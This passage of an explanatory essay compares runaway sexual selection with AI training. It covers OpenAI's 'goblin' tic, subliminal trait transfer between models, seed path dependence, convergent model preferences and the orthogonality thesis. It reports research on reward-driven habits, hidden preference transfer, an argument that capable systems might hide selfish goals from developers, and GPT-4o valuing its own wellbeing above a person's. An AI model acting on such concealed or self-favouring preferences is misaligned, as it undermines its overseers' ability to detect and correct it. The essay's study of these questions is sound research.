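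The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

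The instructions explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff compared responses to the same tasks with and without creature words, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". (The figure says how often the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly.)

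OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. The two kinds of response evidently depend on many of the same parameters, so training on one also changed the other.

Reusing the model's own responses could then spread the habit further. OpenAI describes the loop in five steps:

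1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. The model becomes even more inclined to produce the tic.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI published no comparison of training with and without the reused examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread they caused.

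OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It launched without a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes a user who found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which allows an exception only where a creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

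A fixed preference can produce growth that looks like a runaway. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's responses mention a goblin, and responses that do are 1.2 times as likely as the others to become training examples for the next model. If that preference stays constant and each new model reproduces the mix of examples it learned from, the share of responses that mention a goblin rises to about 6 per cent after ten rounds, 28 per cent after twenty and 71 per cent after thirty.

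If the developers then stop favouring goblins but keep reusing responses, the share of responses that mention goblins stays roughly the same, because each model is trained to imitate the last. This is a little like Lande's line of equilibria, where nothing pushes a population back towards plain males. The copying might help explain why GPT-5.5 kept the habit without the Nerdy personality, though its training may also have included the old reward.

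The goblin case starts much like Fisher's account. OpenAI wanted playfulness, as Fisher's females at first wanted good fliers, and the reward came to favour a trait that often accompanied playfulness. The trait then spread to places where it served no purpose, partly through copies of earlier successes.

A runaway also requires the preference to change, and OpenAI gives no sign that the reward favoured goblins more strongly because goblins had become common. The reward was part of the training setup, so staff could delete it once they understood the problem. This is closer to sensory bias, where males evolve traits that suit a response females already have. The process would have been closer to a runaway if OpenAI had used goblin-prone models to judge responses when training later models, and if those judges had scored goblins higher than earlier judges did.

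### A preference passed on through numbers

A search of the training data could reveal the goblins, but a preference can also pass from one model to another through examples that never mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In the experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining responses, without telling it anything about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers "cat".

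Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers and students that had started from different random parameters. The preference did not pass between those models, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts. This control is important because if the numbers had contained information about cats that any model could learn from, it should not have mattered which model was trained on them.

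A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose parameters have shifted slightly, by *d*, because it learned to like cats. When the student learns to match the teacher's output on a list of numbers, how far it moves in the direction of *d* is proportional to

η(s · d)²

where *s* records how sensitive that output is to each parameter. A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. If the two models began with different random parameters, the same shift could mean something quite different in each, and the guarantee disappears.

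*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) demonstrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student network trained to match a teacher network's responses to pure noise still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, provided the two began with the same parameters.

In larger language models, a shared starting point helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers without the bias. The table gives results for Pythia, a family of small open models, and for pairs that combined Pythia with OLMo, a different design.

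| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
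| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So the original control needs a qualification, because a preference can pass between unrelated models, though usually much less strongly. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer between different models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

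Part of the explanation may be that the message is less hidden than it looked. A fondness for an animal apparently changes how often a model picks certain numbers, and some other models respond to those frequencies. Tang and colleagues took number lists from an unbiased model and replaced each number with a random one, drawn so that numbers appeared as often as they did at the start of the biased teacher's lists. These random lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

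The effect also depends on the model's opening instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a model called Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent when given the standard opening instructions used in training, but in only about 13 per cent without them.

Nief and colleagues also argue that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all the parameters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that it was usually absent after full retraining, and that methods which restrict how much a model can change made it stronger.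 But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia after retraining every parameter, so calling it an artefact of LoRA is probably too strong.

Subliminal learning resembles the inheritance in runaway selection, but it has no equivalent of mate choice. A model's outputs can carry its preferences along with whatever the developers wanted to copy, just as males with long trains carry genes for liking long trains. Subliminal learning also suggests that deleting every mention of goblins from a dataset might not remove all the traces left by a goblin-loving model.

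But the teacher's love of cats did not affect which lists the researchers kept. To complete Fisher's loop, a model would have to favour some outputs over others, and training on those outputs would have to give the next model a stronger version of that preference. These experiments show that training on a model's outputs can pass on a preference, but they don't show the preference growing stronger from one model to the next.

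### Is evolution the right comparison?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, make the best-known comparison between evolution and AI training in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that natural selection shaped humans purely for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. If such long and intense selection did not produce minds that want reproductive success, they see little reason to expect gradient descent to do better. Their argument doesn't depend on runaway selection.

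Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objected to earlier versions of this argument. He points out that evolution slowly changes the genes that help set up a brain, and the brain then does its own learning. He roughly estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in the 20 years evolution takes to make one. When the brain dies, what it learned is lost, except for what passes on through culture. AI training differs because gradient descent adjusts the network directly.

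On this view, modern people who use contraception are new brains that learned from different experiences, rather than the equivalent of a trained model misbehaving in a new setting. Pope concludes that we should ask what caused a result in evolution and whether AI training has the same cause. If it doesn't, he argues, the evolutionary result is not evidence about AI. He compares people who ignore this to engineers who worry that their cars will explode because another company's cars, which had landmines for hubcaps, exploded.

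Defenders of the analogy reply that it doesn't depend on these details. Evolution gave people broad drives, such as curiosity and a fear of death, and people worked out how to act on them. When circumstances changed, the same drives produced unprecedented behaviour, such as a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. An AI system with similarly broad drives could surprise its developers just as much. Critics answer that people thousands of years ago would easily have understood why anyone would want to end a disease, so the behaviour changed much more than the values did.

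Pope's point about two levels is weaker against the argument from peahens, at least if their preference is mostly inherited. Lande's model does not depend on what a peahen learns during her life. But Pope's demand for a shared cause still applies fully. A fixed loss function lacks the feedback that causes a runaway, so in that case a peacock's train is very weak evidence about an AI system's goals.

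Pope does see a risk in models repeatedly refining their own training data, which he says "allows strange feedback loops" that could lead a system away from human values. He mentions Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rewrites texts and then trains on them. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He is less confident about the long-term effects of training new models on the outputs of old ones.

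The goblin example supports both points. OpenAI found the cause and could act on it, but only after the habit had appeared in several models. The habit also spread, almost in proportion, to responses without the Nerdy instructions, so "similar situations" can include more than developers expect.

Other critics think selective breeding is a closer analogy than natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Most dogs live well with people, which is what people bred them to do, so it would be odd to call them a failure for not trying to maximise their number of descendants. Gradient descent should also be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter in response to each example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model can already represent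 ideas such as human welfare, whereas a dog's genes contain no description of what its owner wants.

One reply is that a system can represent an idea without caring about it. Another is that breeders can select only for behaviour they see. If two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in the kennel, breeders can't select between them, even if one would be dangerous in a much more capable animal, such as a superintelligent dog that loves its owners but wants to improve them.

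The breeding analogy also doesn't rule out a runaway. Suppose judges at dog shows learn what a good pug looks like from past winners, and flat faces tend to win. Each generation of winners could then lead the judges to prefer a slightly flatter face, even though breeders control every mating.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, use breeding to answer a different evolutionary argument. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish, power-seeking AI systems. He relied on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different models, keep the ones that do well and reuse their features.

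Boudry and Friederich accept this, but point out that dogs meet the three conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They call this domestication but don't claim that it is safe, since an army could breed AI systems for killing as people have bred dogs for fighting.

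Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He noted that biologists see little theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and that a capable system might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve, and that the argument from deception is close to circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to hide it. But they agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human control.

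Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. That test works for selfishness but is less useful for runaway selection. The goblins appeared even though OpenAI decided which models to train and release. Darwin called this kind of breeding "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without meaning to change it.

For a runaway, it matters more who controls the standard by which models are judged. A company could approve every new model but leave older models to write the training examples and judge the results. The new models would still count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test, but their preferences could change from one generation to the next without anyone choosing the direction.

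## Do trained models end up with arbitrary, path-dependent preferences?

The most direct test is to train a model several times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and compare the results. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

If trained models ended up with different lasting preferences, which preference each one got would be arbitrary. Even if they all ended up with the same preference, its content might still be arbitrary, because training could produce the same pointless taste every time.

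Few researchers can afford to train a large model more than once. For example, most of the results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) come from a single trained model, because testing one model many times is much cheaper than training another.

### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly affect what the final model does in unfamiliar situations, so intervening early could have a large effect. According to the post, if it is low, training produces much the same result despite such changes, and we need worry less that one laboratory's model will be safe and another's unsafe. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used this distinction to ask whether training would produce deceptive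 systems, and argued that it might whether path dependence is high or low.

Some evidence already suggested that training leaves part of a model's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal test scores can behave differently on data unlike the test data. The artificial networks that learned to recognise a frog's call by different routes also behaved differently on such data.

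Changing the random seed tests for only one kind of path dependence. Nearly every seed might lead to the same final model, while a deliberate change to the first few steps of training leads to a different one. So if models trained from different seeds turn out alike, chance has little influence, but a developer's early decisions could still have a lot.

### Same recipe, different seeds

Models that differ only in their random seeds mostly acquire similar language skills. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models assigned to each next word. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. The models also agreed less reliably on content words, such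 as nouns, than on function words, such as "the". A preference for one person or animal over another would presumably show up in content words.

Language modelling was largely stable across the fifty training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025). *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst of three seeds on grammar tests averaged 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results suggest that skills vary little between runs, but preferences may vary more. Text contains a great deal of evidence about which sentences are grammatical, and it may contain much less about which of two outcomes a model should prefer.

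*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), a study of cognitive biases, comes closer to the question. The researchers took two models already trained on large collections of text (pretraining), fine-tuned each with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers asked a model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The biases varied only a little between seeds, though slightly more than factual knowledge did.

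Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two models' fine-tuning data. Models that shared a pretrained network had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data, so most of the pattern was in place before fine-tuning. But they varied the seed only in fine-tuning, so we don't know whether repeating the pretraining with a different seed would have produced the same biases.

Seeds can matter more for safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned the same way with different seeds scored 0.73 for harmfulness in one run and 0.82 in another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, and chance affected only how much.

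In a reinforcement-learning experiment, even the direction of the effect varied between runs with the same reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while three that rewarded faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The runs differed more than the two rewards did, so training only one model with each reward could have led to the wrong conclusion about which reward worked better.

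These studies support the modest claim that some details of a model's behaviour are arbitrary in outcome. None of them found that changing the seed gave a model a different lasting goal, but none tested for this.

### When earlier training leaves a preference behind

The clearest evidence of path dependence comes from an experiment that varied the order and content of training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most members of one group, such as Democrats, answer differently from most members of another, such as Republicans. They built eleven sets of training examples in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

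They trained models on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO makes a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers and favours the ones with higher rewards.

On questions covered by the training examples, every sequence of methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data. A model that learned from a mostly Democratic set leaned further towards Democratic answers than the set did. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. As with a fixed reward model, the exaggeration did not become a runaway process.

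Liu and colleagues then made eleven versions of one Llama model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and trained them all further. When this second stage was supervised fine-tuning, a training set with 40 to 60 per cent Democratic answers made any version even-handed. With DPO, a balanced set changed each version's leaning only slightly, and making a strongly partisan version even-handed required a clear majority of answers from the other side. In some sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers made the model even-handed.

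Models trained with the same final method and data can end up with different preferences, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO gets little training signal when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the rewards hardly differ. This may be why GRPO has difficulty removing an extreme preference.

A model's history can also affect how firmly it holds a preference. Liu and colleagues tried to make models that favoured Republican answers switch sides. In two-stage training, the flip rate for one intervention averaged 0.10 for models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 0.02 for models that had favoured Republican answers from the beginning. The preference held from the beginning resembles the entrenched proxy goal in Kidd's comparison more than it resembles any point on Lande's line of equilibria.

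The experiment shows that later training won't necessarily remove an unwanted preference that arises early. The preference may also spread to other models, since student models trained on a partisan model's outputs acquired its leaning even when the examples contained no explicit opinion questions, much as in subliminal learning. The experiment doesn't show that such preferences arise by accident, because Liu and colleagues put them there.

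*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, which carried no useful information. The two models still changed differently. The difference must have come from their earlier training, although the experiment measured capabilities rather than preferences.

### Do preferences converge as models grow?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different developers have roughly similar preferences, whereas we might expect different ones if training left preferences to chance. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders.

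From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number representing how strongly a model favours it. Their method treats each utility as varying around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the utilities correctly predict choices that Mazeika and colleagues did not use to estimate them, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking describes them well.

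Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 per cent of the time. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers pretrain the models on overlapping data.

Some of the preferences the models shared were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably no developer intended either preference, so both could be arbitrary in content. Both also conflict with what the developer wanted.

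The convergence is evidence against arbitrary outcomes, but part of it may come from the measurement. Small models are less decisive, so their estimated utilities are noisier, and two noisy rankings will differ even if the underlying preferences are the same. As models grow and answer more consistently, their rankings would become more alike even if their preferences didn't change.

### Do models act on these preferences?

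*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a language model's stated preferences (the principles it endorses in general terms) from its revealed preferences (the choices it makes in concrete situations). In people, the two can differ, as when someone says she cares about the rainforest but gives up nothing to protect it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences like those in *Utility Engineering* motivate any behaviour. The utilities they estimated for seven models predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, which confirms that the choices were coherent. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

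| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

In the first comparison, the judges, which were other language models that did not see the outcomes, preferred each version about equally often. A direct appeal for effort usually improved the models' work, so they could have done better. They also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so an outcome can affect a model's effort. But the models' own rankings did not predict their effort.

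This weakens the case for calling the preferences final goals in Bostrom's sense, because the models could easily have brought about what they said they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. That shows the preferences carry over from multiple choice to free answers, but not that the models work towards the outcomes they prefer.

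Other tests of consistency give mixed results. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares models' choices in everyday dilemmas before and after researchers spell out the values behind each option. Larger models generally changed their choices less, which agrees with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. That result concerns models' judgments of people's preferences rather than the models' own preferences, so it doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*.

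### When the wording makes the preference

A measured preference may also depend on how researchers ask about it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models come from the models or from the survey's design. *Mind the Gap* (2026) raises a similar problem for the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

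In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from four developers to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities. They phrased the question in 50 slightly different ways to measure how much wording matters. All five models tended to choose the larger number, in 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons, and to prefer names popular in 2020 to names popular in 1960. They also leaned towards prime numbers. These preferences have no obvious purpose, and they appear in models from competing companies.

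Some of the weaker preferences may be due to chance. The preference in the paper's title is for soft, rounded sounds, and names with those sounds won between 53 and 62 per cent of comparisons. As a control, Blumer and colleagues ranked the names at random three times, and one of these rankings put the softer name higher in 58 per cent of comparisons.

Even the stronger preferences depended on how the question was asked. Understandably, models tended to pick the alphabetically earlier name when asked which they would "put first". Other rewordings had large effects for no obvious reason, and some reversed a preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in the question 82 per cent of the time. Researchers can get a stable figure by averaging over many wordings and both orders, but that figure may reflect the average of many different responses more than a preference the model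 has.

### The same tree, again and again

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also just to pick a word, repeating each question eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those for tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

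People are less predictable than the models. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers given by American undergraduates who had listed members of the same categories about twenty years earlier.

| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 33% | 32% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
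| The United States, for a country | 66% | 0.2% |

Wording matters here too. "Diamond" made up 30 per cent of the models' answers when they were asked for a gemstone and 88 per cent when they were asked for a precious stone. "Oak" was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the instruction to answer in one word, so that preference at least does not depend on that instruction.

Longer answers also converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that responses from 42 models stayed similar when researchers paraphrased the question. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for responses from different people. Parikh cautions that such scores can be high even for genuinely different answers, a problem he avoids by matching single words.

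The models are not identical, however. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked to name a cheese. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on qualities such as pleasantness, and each model's particular reactions to particular words explained 16.9 per cent of the variation on average. The figure was 4.8 per cent for pleasantness and 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine a word seemed.

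### Shared values or shared data?

Models may agree because the data and the objective would lead almost any capable model to similar preferences. Alternatively, they may agree only because developers happen to use similar data and methods, in which case models trained on different text would disagree.

Much of the agreement is already present after pretraining. Parikh gave base models, which have been through pretraining only, about six of the other models' common answers to each question. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain this well. If models picked among the known answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourite answer would average 12 per cent of responses instead of 63 per cent.

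Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to change a base model's favourites in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. When they taught it only the format of a metaphor, it tended to compare time to a river. They then added a training example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still used the river 48 per cent of the time. It adopted the sandwich only after they included five to seven copies of the example. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a shared preference but rarely introduces one.

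"Serendipity" is a partial exception. A large OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common word, at 14 per cent. The word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Later training reduced its share to 2 per cent, and two smaller models never produced it. Developers' later choices can also change many favourites at once. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

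All this fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The 105 models are not independent, because their developers draw on much of the same web text and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among separately evolved populations would be. None of these studies ran the test needed to tell the explanations apart, which would be to train models on text with little overlap, repeat each training run with several seeds, and see whether the models still agreed.

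For now, the shared favourites look most like sensory bias. They seem arbitrary, since nothing in training required a preference for oaks or large numbers, but they are fairly predictable given today's data and methods. The favourite tree might have been different if the internet's content had been different. There is less evidence that the favourites are harmful, although a model that outputs "oak" 95 per cent of the time has become worse at predicting what people would say, which is what pretraining rewarded.

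## What follows for the orthogonality thesis?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, but people also use the name for two stronger claims. The first is that an agent with odd goals is no less capable than one with sensible goals. The second is that training and competition will produce minds with widely varying goals. Runaway selection bears mainly on the second claim, because runaway selection concerns how preferences arise.

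### Three claims with one name

Bostrom himself makes the possibility claim, that a mind with almost any goal could exist. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised designs that no real computer could run and as physical machines. He then argues that if people can build AI systems as intelligent as themselves, they can give those systems a very broad range of goals. Finally, he argues that the same is true of any superintelligent system that people could build, directly or indirectly. Armstrong concludes that we can't presume a system is moral just because it is intelligent.

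Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis adds that an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that makes them for money. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but they would be just as impossible for someone the aliens had paid.

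The variety claim is about what to expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the possibility claim and then relying on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship in practice. Bostrom himself allowed that a mind's history could matter, and the post quotes his remark that a member of an intelligent social species might have motives related to cooperation.

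| Claim | What would count against it | What runaway selection could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: a mind with almost any goal could exist | A reason why high intelligence rules out some goals | Almost nothing, since the claim covers minds that never evolved |
| Strong form: an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own | An agent that is worse at making paperclips because it wants them | Very little, since the time a peahen spends comparing males is part of pursuing her goal |
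| Variety: minds that arise by training or competition differ widely in their goals | Separate histories that keep leading to the same goals | Examples of preferences that history or chance decided |

The case for caution about AI may not need the variety claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a modest reading of the thesis, on which training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare. That reading is enough to make extreme confidence before deployment unwise, even without evidence from sexual selection.

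### Similar minds, different tastes

Males of closely related manakin species court with backward slides, snapping leaps or a violin-like note. The females of these species are presumably about equally intelligent, although the studies described earlier didn't measure this. If they are, their preferences vary while their ability stays about the same, as the variety claim would predict.

But this variation is in one narrow kind of preference. All these females also want food and safety, and a manakin that didn't care about eating would leave no descendants. Preferences can vary this much only where selection between the alternatives is weak. By analogy, we might expect trained systems to differ most in preferences that hardly affect their training scores. That variety would be much more limited than the claim suggests.

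The birds are also evidence about only one level of ability, because manakins differ in their preferences but are roughly equal in ability. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) uses the example of chess computers, which play at different strengths but all have the same goal. Neither case shows what happens to an odd goal when the system that has it becomes far more capable, which is what people mostly disagree about.

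Two equally clever people can have different tastes in music, so it is already familiar that intelligence doesn't settle every preference. The Fisher process adds a way for such differences to arise without a designer, even in identical surroundings. It adds less if the courtship dances all test the same vigour.

### Can ability and values be separated?

Comparing manakins in this way treats a bird's ability and her preferences as separate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the two are not separate in evolved intelligence. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison before it can kill, so its sense of taste stands in for natural selection. Animals have many such stand-ins, which also make decisions manageable by ruling out most possible actions in advance.

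Heylighen thinks a machine with one overriding goal would lack them. To make as many paperclips as possible, it would have to consider everything that might get in the way, including termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust. No physical computer could finish this search. Philosophers call the difficulty of telling what is relevant the frame problem.

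If wanting only paperclips made an agent this helpless, the strong form of the thesis would be false. But a person whom the aliens paid for paperclips would face the same termites and sunspots, and would get by with rules of thumb about what to worry about. A machine that wanted paperclips could presumably use the same rules. Intelligence may well require many preferences about where to direct attention, but those preferences could serve very different goals.

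Heylighen thinks language models avoid the frame problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would propose human flesh as a raw material. This is an argument against the variety claim, and the similar preferences of models from different developers give it some support. But zero is too confident, and GPT-4o's unequal weighting of American and Japanese lives suggests that models also learn values people wouldn't want them to have.

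Purposeless mate preferences, if they exist, would also complicate Heylighen's account of animals, which assumes that evolved values are directed at fitness. On Lande's line of equilibria, a preference may have begun by favoring males that natural selection also favored, but a female who follows it no longer leaves more descendants than one who doesn't.

### Would competition wear an odd goal away?

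In the models of mate choice, a useless preference slowly erodes if choosing reduces fitness even slightly. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts something similar for machines that keep improving themselves and have to compete. It argues that such a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, but that a petty goal probably wouldn't last.

A machine devoted to making paperclips would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep that goal after learning that it came from an accident of training, and resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid these burdens. The essay predicts that they would win, though not that they would be kind to people.

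An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI system a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. It argues that systems that waste no resources on paperclips would get better at continuing to exist and would eventually displace the rest. The mate-choice models also suggest that selection would remove such goals, but at a different pace. A pencil falls faster the further it tilts, whereas a preference that reduces fitness declines more slowly as it weakens, and can last for thousands of generations.

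How much a small disadvantage matters therefore depends on how long the competition lasts. In comments on Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took seriously the idea that systems which want only to expand their influence have an advantage. He then considered two projects racing to take over the world, one of them 5 per cent less productive. He estimated that if luck typically doubles or halves each project's productivity, the less productive one still wins about 48 per cent of the time.

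Christiano noted that the disadvantage grows if luck averages out over time. If each project's luck changes independently each round and its gains compound, the less efficient project's chance of being ahead falls to about 30 per cent after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 1,000. A company that trained four new models a year would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds, though systems that copied themselves might complete them much faster.

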